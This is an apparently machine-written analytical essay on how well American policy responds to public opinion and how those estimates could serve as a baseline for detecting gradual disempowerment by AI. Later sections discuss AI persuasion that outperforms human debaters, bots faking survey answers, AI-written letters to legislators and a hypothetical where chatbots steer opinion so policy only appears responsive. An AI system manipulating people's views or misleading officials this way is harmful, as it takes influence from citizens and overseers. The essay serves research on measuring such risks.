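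Giving legislators better information about opinion can only correct mistakes that come from ignorance. Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, measured what constituents wanted with referendum results instead of surveys, which avoids the survey problems that Zelizer raises. He compared these results with 4,192 votes by legislators on 33 laws in ten states. Legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Their own ideology explained most of how they voted, and constituent opinion mattered less. A legislator who is undecided about a spending package may well change his vote after seeing a survey of his district, but one who objects to a law on principle may vote against it even when he already knows that his constituents support it.

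## How large, how varied and how slow the observed opinion changes were

Legislators in New Mexico changed their votes when they learned what their districts thought, although opinion itself had not changed. The other studies depend on real differences in opinion, over time or between places and issues, so they can only show how governments respond to differences that happened to occur.

*Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) compares public support for 103 important bills from 2006 to 2022 with what Congress did on each. It measures support using a survey of tens of thousands of Americans a year. Congress did what the majority wanted on 55 percent of the bills, either by passing a popular bill or by failing to pass an unpopular one.

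### What each study observed

| Study | What varied | How far | Issues | Time policy had to follow | What counted as policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and Shapiro | National support for a policy at two dates | At least about 6 points, seldom 20 | Issues that pollsters asked about repeatedly, 1935–79 | Varied with the survey dates | Direction of policy change |
| Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson | National policy mood | Four large swings, the longest lasting 19 years | Domestic policy as a whole, 1952–96 | About four years | Important liberal laws minus conservative ones |
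| Soroka and Wlezien | Net support for more spending | For defense, swings of about 22 points | Sixteen budget areas in three countries, 1970s to about 2000 | One year | Money spent |
| Gilens | Support for different proposals | From below 20 to above 90 percent | 1,779 proposed federal changes, 1981–2002 | Four years | Adoption of the change |
| Caughey and Warshaw | How liberal each state's public was | Estimates are for a shift of one standard deviation | Economic and cultural policy in the states, 1936–2020 | One year, with eventual effects calculated | Score for how liberal a state's policies are |
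| Butler and Nickerson | What legislators knew about opinion | Opinion did not move | Spending proposals in New Mexico, 2008 | One special session | Legislators' votes |
| *Collective Representation in Congress* | Support for different bills | From 19 to 89 percent | 103 important bills, 2006–22 | Up to two years | Passage by Congress |

Support varies most in the two studies that compare different proposals. In the data on Congress, 19 percent of people supported arming rebels in Syria and 89 percent supported letting the government negotiate drug prices. The House approved the aid to the rebels despite the low support, by attaching it to a general spending bill. The two proposals differ in cost and in who opposes them, so comparing their outcomes cannot show what Congress would do if an unpopular proposal gained 70 points of support.

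Researchers who followed opinion on one question over time saw much smaller changes. Page and Shapiro seldom found a change of 20 points. They could explain nearly all the significant changes by gradual changes in society, such as younger generations replacing older ones, by events such as wars and recessions, or by new information in the media. Younger generations take decades to replace older ones, and many other things can change policy in that time.

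The same events can produce different results depending on how long a study allows for policy to respond. Suppose a popular bill fails in two successive Congresses and passes in the third. *Collective Representation in Congress* treats each Congress as a separate case, so it would count two failures and one success. A study that compared policy at the beginning and end of the six years would count one success and no failures.

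Measuring policy by House votes instead of enacted laws would also make the government look much more responsive. Of the 103 bills, 95 needed the approval of both chambers. The House sided with the majority of the public on 77 percent of these and the Senate on 57 percent. The House passed 87 percent of the popular bills and half of the unpopular ones, while the Senate passed 54 percent and 35 percent, respectively. Studies of floor votes would miss the 43 bills that never received a recorded vote in at least one chamber.

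### When the whole public moves and when one group does

Two studies reached very different results about the public's influence on policy, but they asked different questions. In *The Macro Polity*, Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson asked whether policy moves when the public as a whole moves. They concluded, in a passage quoted by Gilens, that there is "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy". Gilens and Page later asked whether policy would move if median-income citizens changed their minds and the affluent did not. They estimated that average citizens had almost no influence.

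Gilens and Page's model shows how both results could be right. If both income groups become more favorable together, the effect on policy is roughly the sum of their coefficients (0.03 + 0.76 = 0.79). Without the correction for shared survey errors the sum is 0.73, and with a correction for random errors instead it is 0.80. These totals are nearly the same, although the estimate for median-income citizens ranges from strongly negative to strongly positive. Correcting for both kinds of error gives a total of 1.12, but both coefficients in that sum are impossible. Researchers can therefore use the data to estimate roughly how policy responds to a shift that everyone shares, but not to determine whose opinion matters.

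Opinion shifts are also usually shared across income groups. Enns and Wlezien, in *Who Gets Represented?*, analyzed the policy mood of low-, middle- and high-income Americans over time. Movement shared by all three groups accounted for 84.3 percent of the variation, and constant differences between the groups accounted for another 12.3 percent. The remaining 3.4 percent covers everything else, including sampling error and any movement specific to one group. The difference between the middle- and high-income groups had also narrowed in recent years.

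Researchers have therefore had few chances to observe what happens when ordinary citizens change their minds and richer ones don't. Gilens compared different issues instead, but large disagreements between the two groups were uncommon there too. Estimates for the public as a whole are more reliable, but they would not show whether officials had started listening to a different group if the groups' opinions kept changing together.

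### What lies outside the observed range

Estimates based on one range of public support may be wrong outside that range. The table shows the chance that each of two invented governments adopts a proposal at different levels of public support.

| Public support | Government A adopts | Government B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 45% | 55% |
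| 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 55% | 85% |

When support is between 40 and 60 percent, ten more points of support add 5 points to the chance of adoption in both governments, so collecting more data from this range would not reveal any difference between them. Above 60 percent, the effect stays the same in government A. In government B, officials start to fear losing their seats, and ten more points of support add 15 points to the chance of adoption.

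A researcher who extends the straight line from the middle will predict a 55 percent chance at 90 percent support for both governments, which is 30 points too low for government B. If officials in B later stopped worrying about large majorities, the chance at that level of support could fall from 85 to 55 percent. The result would match the researcher's prediction, so the researcher would conclude that nothing had changed.

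The American government's response seems to curve in the same direction, though less sharply. A straight line through the middle of Gilens's fitted model predicts a 48 percent chance of adoption at 95 percent support, but proposals with support above 90 percent had about a 60 percent chance. The evidence on separate income groups covers a narrower range of support. When Enns matched proposals to remove Simpson's paradox, he had to drop nearly all of those with support below 20 or above 80 percent because they had no counterpart.

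Partisan disagreement also limits how one-sided national opinion can become. If Democrats and Republicans are equal in number and independents fall halfway between them, national support cannot exceed 100 percent minus half the gap between the parties. When the parties are 70 points apart, for example, support can reach at most 65 percent, with every member of one party and 30 percent of the other in favor. Support can reach 90 percent only if the gap is 20 points or less.

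This makes it risky to combine evidence from different studies into a single curve. Coggins and colleagues found the thermostatic pattern on issues that divide the parties, but near-unanimous support occurs only where the parties' voters mostly agree. A slope from issues that divide the parties may not describe how government treats issues with near-unanimous support.

Drug prices show that support close to 90 percent does not guarantee quick action. In 2007 and 2019, the House passed bills to let Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, negotiate prices, but neither became law. In 2022, Congress allowed negotiation for a limited number of drugs.

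### Episodes of large or fast change

Same-sex marriage is probably the best recent test of how government responds to a large shift in opinion. About 27 percent of Americans supported it in 1996 and about 60 percent in 2015, when the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. This change is among the largest pollsters have recorded, but it averaged less than 2 points a year.

Policy eventually followed opinion, mostly through the courts. By the time of the Supreme Court's decision, same-sex couples could marry in most states, more often because of a court ruling than a vote by legislators or the public. Congress denied federal recognition to these marriages in 1996 and did not repeal that law until 2022, about a decade after support passed 50 percent. A study that checked only whether Congress acted within four years of that shift would have found that policy did not follow opinion, while counting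 court decisions would have reversed the finding. It would still be unclear why judges who never face voters moved with the public. They may have responded to public opinion, or their own values may have changed for the same reasons the public's did.

Abortion is an earlier case. Page and Shapiro connect growing acceptance of legal abortion with the rise in women's employment and with reports of birth defects caused by rubella and the drug thalidomide. Some states relaxed their laws in the late 1960s, but the Supreme Court set national policy in 1973. Neither case provides much evidence of how elected officials respond to large shifts in opinion. The cases also don't show how policy responds to near-unanimous support, since national support for same-sex marriage was only about 60 percent when the Court ruled.

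Faster changes in opinion usually come with a crisis, but crises are poor evidence about whether policy responds to opinion. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the public strongly supported military action and Congress authorized it within a week. But Congress was reacting to the same attacks and would probably have acted without seeing a poll. In the financial crisis of 2008–9, by contrast, Congress passed economic legislation that most people opposed. *Collective Representation in Congress* identifies that crisis and foreign relations as the main areas in which unpopular bills became law.

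### What none of the studies can see

Researchers can compare policy with opinion only where someone has measured opinion. The survey of opinion on bills in Congress covers five to seven bills a year, chosen for their importance with the help of press coverage and lists of key votes. A majority favored 71 percent of these bills, and average support was 60 percent. One likely reason for their popularity is that the majority party has recently won an election and prefers to bring forward bills that people like. As a result, only about 30 bills in the survey provide evidence of how Congress treats proposals that most people oppose.

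Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, started from the government's agenda instead of the polls. He examined hundreds of national issues between 1947 and 2000 and found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to what happened. He also revisited published studies and found that the apparent connection between opinion and policy depends on whether researchers begin with survey questions and look up what the government did, or begin with the legislative agenda and look for survey questions. Polls often don't ask about the concrete options before Congress, so both groups of researchers may be right about the issues they studied.

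*Collective Representation in Congress* suggests that researchers would find policy matching majority opinion more often if polls covered every issue. Many unpopular ideas never find a sponsor, so the government does what the public wants by ignoring them. Many existing laws, such as the requirement to put nutrition labels on food, are so widely accepted that pollsters no longer ask about them.

These would be cases of congruence, but not evidence of responsiveness. Americans have not turned against nutrition labels, so nobody knows how long Congress would take to abolish them if they did. A demand to reverse a settled policy could meet more resistance than a demand for a new one, because companies and agencies have adapted to the existing rules. The best-known American example of such a reversal, the repeal of Prohibition in 1933, came two years before the survey data begin.

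Most studies also stop when a law passes. Legislators often write laws in general terms and leave agencies to decide what those laws mean in practice. Wlezien considers the shortage of research on this stage an especially important limitation. He and Soroka found a surprisingly weak connection between what Congress appropriates and what agencies later spend. Implementation attracts less public attention than legislation, which gives interest groups more opportunity to influence it. Agencies invite public comments on proposed rules, but organized groups tend to dominate the process.

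If Congress passed a popular law to limit pollution and the responsible agency exempted most factories, Gilens would still count the law as adopted, and it would still add one to an index of liberal laws. Soroka and Wlezien's spending data go further by recording what agencies spent, but they don't show what the money achieved. Public influence could weaken considerably when agencies carry out laws, and most of the estimates in the comparison wouldn't change.

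### Whether responsiveness has been stable

A past estimate is most useful as a baseline if responsiveness was fairly constant before the change a researcher wants to detect. The national evidence is mixed. According to figures that Barabas cites, Monroe found that policy agreed with majority opinion in 63 percent of cases in the 1960s and 1970s but only 55 percent in the 1980s and early 1990s. Jacobs and Shapiro also reported a decline, from 67 percent.

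Such a decline could happen even if the government responded to public opinion exactly as before. Suppose it always adopts 45 percent of the changes that a majority supports and 25 percent of those that a majority opposes. If a majority supports 40 percent of the proposals in a survey, policy matches opinion 63 percent of the time. If a majority supports two-thirds of them, policy matches opinion only 55 percent of the time, because the majority wants change more often and the government usually doesn't make it. Monroe's figures could therefore have fallen because pollsters asked about different proposals or because the public wanted more change, rather than because the government became less responsive.

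Other evidence does not show a continuing decline. *Collective Representation in Congress* combines Gilens's data with the newer survey and finds that policy matched majority opinion about 40 to 60 percent of the time between 1981 and 2022, and if anything more often in the 2000s than in the 1980s. The newer figures are imprecise, however, because each four-year average includes only about 24 bills. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the rate could move between 40 and 60 percent by chance.

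The match rate is also a weak measure of influence. Of the 103 bills, 71 percent had majority public support and 49 percent passed. If passage had been unrelated to support, the match rate would still have been about 50 percent, against the actual 55 percent. A complete loss of public influence over these outcomes might therefore lower the match rate by only 5 points, which would be very hard to detect with so few bills.

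Gilens's data give a different picture of the longer trend, with national responsiveness lowest in the mid-1960s and highest in 2001–2004. In *Holding Politicians Accountable*, a response to Gilens's work, the journalist Yglesias points out that the mid-1960s produced Medicare and Medicaid, while he considers George W. Bush's first term a failure. He infers that responsiveness to surveys is not particularly important for good government. But a government that passes popular programs is still unresponsive if it is equally willing to pass unpopular ones. Responsive policy is also not necessarily good policy, so Yglesias's objection does not show that Gilens measured responsiveness incorrectly.

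In the states, Caughey and Warshaw found a clear increase in responsiveness on economic issues, most of it after 1992. The national decline that Monroe found does not necessarily conflict with this, because it ended in the early 1990s, just as the main increase in the states began. Gilens's data and the record of Congress also both suggest that national policy followed opinion at least as well in the early 2000s as in the 1980s. The evidence does conflict on the 1960s, when Monroe found a relatively good match between policy and opinion and Gilens found low responsiveness.

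Responsiveness has therefore probably changed over time, and a later researcher's conclusions would depend on which period they used as the baseline. For example, a future one-year effect of 0.06 on state economic policy would be half the estimate for 1993–2020 but twice the estimate for 1965–92.

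## Using the estimates as a baseline when AI takes part in government

American governments became more responsive to public opinion in some decades and less in others long before they used AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known argument that AI will make governments less responsive. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand over more and more work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply, and people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

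### Why governments might need citizens less

Governments respond to citizens partly because citizens vote. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments also respond because they need people to pay taxes, defend the country and carry out the law. A government can't function without this cooperation, so it has a reason to keep people fairly content even between elections. If AI systems produced most of the country's wealth and did most of the state's work, people could still vote, but they would lose the power they have because the government needs their taxes and labor.

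David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gives a historical version of the argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed educated, free people to compete with other states. He argues that voting in a different party would not help, because every government would face the same competition. He also expects politicians to end up doing little more than passing on AI advice, though at first this may make people feel better represented. If he is right, measured responsiveness could rise before it falls, and an early comparison with the past would look reassuring.

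Kulveit and colleagues also point to rentier states, which get much of their income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI models, makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments provide extensive public services while giving citizens little say in policy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal.

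Evidence from the American states also suggests that a government can depend on its citizens without responding to their opinions. Between 1936 and 1964 the states relied on their residents' work and taxes, yet Caughey and Warshaw found that state economic policy did not respond to changes in opinion. Responsiveness rose later, perhaps because Black southerners could vote and legislative districts had become more equal in population. Dependence may still be necessary for responsiveness, but the studies cannot test this because none covers a democracy that could do without its people's labor.

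*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different objection. It accepts that states may lose their incentive to serve most citizens, but argues that a small number of business owners, executives and officials would then gain power, rather than all humans losing it. People would still own the capital that AI systems work with, and leaders could ask their own AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Everyone would lose power only if the systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their operators did not intend. Studies of responsiveness could not distinguish these outcomes, because policy would stop following public opinion whether a few people or AI systems controlled the government.

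The same essay argues that people can deal with the problem as it emerges, because it would develop slowly. That requires someone to notice it in time, and a baseline would help them do so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that worsens the decline in human influence, and leave out protest, political conflict and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse it. Wlezien's thermostat is a well-documented example of such corrective feedback, but it can protect people's influence only if they know what the government is doing and officials still respond to them.

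*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument presupposes institutions that serve citizens reasonably well today, and that an inaccurate measure of how well they do so would undermine the proposals built on it. The dispute over Gilens's data shows how hard this is to measure. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad, since few people regret that the aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution. A baseline can't answer his question, because it can only help to show whether a decline has happened.

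### Forming opinion

AI systems can already change people's political views in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

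The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Even after being coached with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were less persuasive than it was. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

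The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted version. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. In this group, the effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

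If every adult had one such conversation and all the AI systems argued for the same side, average agreement nationwide would be about 2 points higher some months later. If one adult in ten had one, it would be about 0.2 points higher. Page and Shapiro counted only changes of at least 6 points, though in the percentage in favor rather than in average agreement. The effect of a single round of AI persuasion would probably be too small for ordinary polls to detect.

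Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, however, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same subject would add up. Persuasion would be harder outside the experiment. Participants were paid to take part and typically spent 14 minutes on the conversation, while most people can ignore a political message. If rival campaigns use equally persuasive systems, their effects may largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

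### Measuring opinion

Measuring responsiveness requires surveys that record what people think. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that takes online surveys while posing as a human. It passed 99.8 percent of the standard checks for careless or automated respondents. According to Euronews' *AI poses 'existential threat' to polling* (2025), Westwood also found that it is easy to program such systems to bias a survey's results in a chosen direction.

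Westwood showed that AI systems can fake survey answers but did not show that they often do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and later writers overstate the danger and confuse several distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their manuscript, which discloses that one of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and that another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found little sign of AI-generated answers in online survey data so far. The researchers who did that study also had ties to Prolific, although Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved, called the analysis rigorous.

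For now, dishonest or careless people may be a larger problem for online surveys than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey accounts and evidence that many apparent bots are people abroad answering for money. Genuine respondents also use AI to write answers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* found that AI-written answers are more alike and more positive than human ones, which could hide real differences between groups.

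False answers can make a government look either more or less responsive than it is. Suppose a 10-point rise in public support moves policy by 4 units, a slope of 0.4. If AI systems then make up a fifth of survey respondents and always split evenly for and against, the same rise in public support is measured as only 8 points. Policy still moves by 4 units, so the estimated slope increases to 0.5 even though the government has not changed.

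If the false answers instead fluctuate at random from year to year, they lower the estimated slope. When the variance of this noise is a quarter of the variance in real opinion, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.32, which a researcher could mistake for a loss of public influence. Surveys that choose their own respondents, by home address for example, should be harder for AI systems to enter than panels that anyone can join. Running both kinds at the same time and comparing the results would help to reveal false answers.

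### Carrying opinion to officials

Politicians who learn about public opinion from their mail may have trouble telling which letters come from constituents. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in a 2020 experiment, which they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote liberal and conservative letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. Kreps and Kriner used these letters to train GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's most advanced language model, to write similar ones. They sent the students' letters and GPT-3's to American state legislators and compared how often the legislators replied to each.

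Reply rates differed by only about 2 percentage points overall, and not at all on three of the six issues. Most legislators or their staff evidently couldn't tell the letters apart, or answered them all as a matter of routine. A reply is also much weaker evidence of influence than a vote. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence of an early weakness than of what AI-written letters can do today.

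Large numbers of false letters could harm real constituents by misleading legislators about their views or by leading legislators to ignore their mail. Suppose a legislator receives 100 real letters for a bill and 100 against it, and an interest group adds 300 AI-written letters in favor. He would then see 80 percent support, although his real correspondents are evenly divided. If he learns of the false letters and starts ignoring his mail, the 200 real writers lose their influence too. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025), a follow-up project, examines how awareness that letters may be AI-written affects political attitudes and behavior.

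AI can also write the replies. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments in which Kreps and Maurice Jakesch compared how much people trusted standard replies from a legislator's office with personalized ones written with AI's help. It concludes that AI can increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. But a better reply doesn't mean that the legislator has read the letter or will vote differently. An office's replies could improve while it pays less attention to what people want.

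### Making and applying policy

Governments have begun to use AI to analyse public responses to consultations. In 2025 the Scottish government used Consult, an AI tool built by the British government, to find the main themes in more than 2,000 responses to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. British officials said its results were nearly identical to those of people who had done the same work by hand. Such a tool could strengthen public influence if it processes responses that busy officials would have skipped, but could weaken it if it leaves out an unusual argument and nobody reads the originals.

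American agencies have gone further. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, had built an AI tool to identify federal regulations for repeal. The housing department had used it to review more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft regulations. That month, Medicare began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Medicare says that a qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

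None of these reports measures whether the public gained or lost influence. Most of the responsiveness studies track policy only until a law passes, so they would miss an AI system that wrongly refused one in ten eligible applicants. Soroka and Wlezien's spending data might show a fall in the money paid out, but they wouldn't show that software had caused it.

### How the slope could mislead

If AI shapes public opinion and policy then follows, people could lose influence even if the slope of policy on opinion stays the same. Suppose a 10-point rise in support has always moved policy by 5 units, a slope of 0.5. Opinion used to change because of wars, recessions and people's own experience, but now it changes mostly because one company's chatbots favor certain policies. The slope is still 0.5, even though the company now decides which direction policy moves.

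A government could look responsive while ignoring the public. For example, it might decide on 200 proposals by tossing a coin. Half of the proposals start with 40 percent support and half with 60 percent, and the government chooses 50 from each group. It then runs AI campaigns that raise support for the chosen proposals by 20 points before passing them. Pollsters survey the public after the campaigns.

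| Support when pollsters ask | Proposals | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

Adoption now rises steeply with public support, although no citizen's view affected any decision. Opinion also moved before policy did, so the order of events would not reveal the campaigns. A lasting shift of 20 points is far larger than Hackenburg and colleagues found, but smaller shifts would produce a weaker version of the same pattern.

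To detect this, researchers would need to know why opinion changed as well as by how much. They could survey people before a campaign starts, or compare people who use a particular chatbot with similar people who don't. Persuasion by AI doesn't always reduce people's influence. Someone who learns from a chatbot that a tax would cost her money, and turns against it for that reason, is arguably better able to pursue her own interests.

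A lower slope after AI arrives would not show that AI was the cause, because the slope can also fall for other reasons. A more divided Congress might pass fewer of the changes that people want, interest groups might grow stronger, or pollsters might start asking about less prominent issues. Comparing agencies or states that adopted AI at different times would give better evidence, provided they did not differ in other ways that affect responsiveness.

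### How long a decline would take to detect

Even a real decline could take decades to confirm. Consider a baseline slope of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, based on 40 yearly observations. (These are round numbers for a typical national time series, not the results of a particular study.) A researcher estimates a new slope from n years of data collected after the change and compares it with the old one. If the new data are as informative per year as the old, the standard error of the difference is:

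0.2 × √(1 + 40/n)

The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least 1.96 times this standard error. If responsiveness has fallen to zero, the expected difference is 0.6, which reaches the threshold after about 30 years. If responsiveness has fallen by half, the expected difference is 0.3, which never reaches the threshold. Uncertainty in the baseline keeps the standard error at 0.2 or more however long the researcher waits, so 0.3 is at most 1.5 times the standard error.

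A dataset like Gilens's does better because it has many cases each year. His has 1,779 proposals from 22 years, or about 81 a year. The slope for median-income support, entered alone, is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.08, so the standard error of a difference is 0.08 × √(1 + 1,779/n), where n is now the number of new proposals. If the slope fell by half, the expected difference would be 0.32, which would reach the threshold after about 562 new proposals, or seven years of surveys. The researcher must then wait four more years to learn whether the government adopted the last of them, for a total of eleven years.

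These times are still optimistic, because when the expected difference only just reaches the threshold, the actual estimate will fall below it half the time. Researchers planning a study usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The table gives the years of new data needed for each chance of detection. The Gilens-type rows leave out the four-year wait for outcomes.

| Baseline | Fall in responsiveness | Years for a 50% chance | Years for an 80% chance |
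|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly data | To zero | 30 | About 270 |
| Yearly data | By half | Never | Never |
| Gilens-type data | To zero | 1.4 | 3 |
| Gilens-type data | By half | 7 | 21 |

With yearly data, the chance of detecting a fall by half never exceeds about 32 percent. Testing only for a decline would shorten the 30 years to 17, but the expected difference after a fall by half would still never reach the test's threshold.

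The calculation assumes that responsiveness drops suddenly and then stays at its new level. If it instead fell by half steadily over twenty years, detecting the decline by comparing the average slopes before and after it began would take about 29 years of Gilens-type data instead of seven. The calculation also treats each case as independent, although several of Gilens's questions concern the same policy. It assumes that opinion varies as much as before, that the surveys remain equally accurate, and that responsiveness would otherwise have been stable. If any of these assumptions is wrong, detection could take longer or the result could be misleading.

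The faster method also measures something less useful, because most of the slope of 0.64 could come from coincidental representation. By Gilens and Page's estimates, the slope would fall only to about 0.6 if median-income citizens lost all their separate influence, so a researcher could add proposals for decades without detecting the loss.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects. But a yearly series on public influence over national policy would probably give its warning too late, so people would need faster evidence to respond to problems as they emerge.

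### AI regulation as a current example

AI regulation could be a test of whether the American government still responds to public opinion, because public support for it is high. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 percent wanted faster development with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of adults worried more that regulation would not go far enough, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

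The government's record on AI regulation in 2025 was mixed. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In September California enacted a law, effective January 2026, requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress ended the year without passing general AI rules.

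Researchers could draw different conclusions from these events, depending on what they count. The Senate vote and the outcome in California matched majority opinion, but the House vote and the president's order did not. A study of federal laws would record no change. Under Gilens's rule, a proposal from a spring 2025 survey has until spring 2029 to become policy, so its outcome is still open.

Even a final outcome on AI regulation would be weak evidence of whether policy follows public opinion. Support for regulation was already high in these polls, so they show no shift in opinion that policy could follow. Congress also took years to act on drug prices, though public support for action was even higher, so a failure to regulate AI quickly would be normal for American government. If regulation did pass, that would not show that the public had influence, because some officials favor regulation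 for their own reasons. The survey questions are also general, and people who want "rules" may disagree about every particular bill.

In a Gilens-type dataset, this would be one of about 81 proposals that year. The issue is still worth following closely because the companies with the most at stake also supply the chatbots that people may consult about it. If support for regulation fell, researchers would need to find out whether the chatbots had contributed, which a poll of public support alone cannot show.

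### Measures that might change sooner

Researchers could get earlier warning by studying the separate steps between opinion and policy, which may weaken before the overall slope does. This is an inference from where AI enters the process and how precisely researchers can measure each step, and no one has tested it.

One step is the public's reaction to policy, which could weaken if AI systems gave people a distorted picture of government decisions. Wlezien's estimate for defense (2.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4, from 15 years of data) is precise enough to be useful. By the same calculation as before, a halving of this reaction would reach the 5 percent threshold after about eight years, and a complete loss after less than two. This assumes that defense spending will vary as much as it did during the Reagan buildup. If spending varied less, the public would have less to react to,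 and detection would take longer.

Experiments on officials could give results within a single legislative session, because researchers would not have to wait for opinion to change. They could repeat the New Mexico experiment every few years to see whether legislators still vote differently when they learn what their districts want. Each experiment would have to be much larger than the original. Suppose the information raises the share of legislators voting with their districts by 20 percentage points in the first experiment and has no effect in a later one. With one vote from each of 112 legislators per experiment, the difference between the two would usually not be statistically significant. With 400 legislators in each, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

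A smaller effect could mean that legislators had stopped caring about their districts, or that they already knew the results because AI had made opinion easier to measure. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking legislators to estimate opinion before they receive the survey. If their estimates had become more accurate, the smaller effect might be good news.

For decisions inside agencies, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle an outcome if their members agree. It notes that there is no widely accepted measure of the decline in human agency. Its proposed measures include how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any three members can settle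 a matter. If AI systems held two of the seats, one human could settle it with their support, but the three humans could outvote the systems only if they all agreed.

Moon and Boudreaux also consider cases in which AI systems have no vote but determine which options reach the people who do. Records of who decides what could reveal such changes as soon as an agency reorganized its work, long before a national slope changed. But formal authority can be misleading, because a clinician who approves every recommendation from an AI system would still count as a member of the coalition.

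*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for that problem directly by slipping in cases that the human reviewer should reject and counting how many get through. An agency could run such a test in weeks and repeat it every year. The same post warns against treating heavy use of AI as evidence of lost influence, because people may be using it to do more of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues likewise want research that distinguishes AI that adds to human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. The share of planted cases that a reviewer catches while using AI shows whether they are still exercising judgment, whatever the agency's rules say about human oversight.
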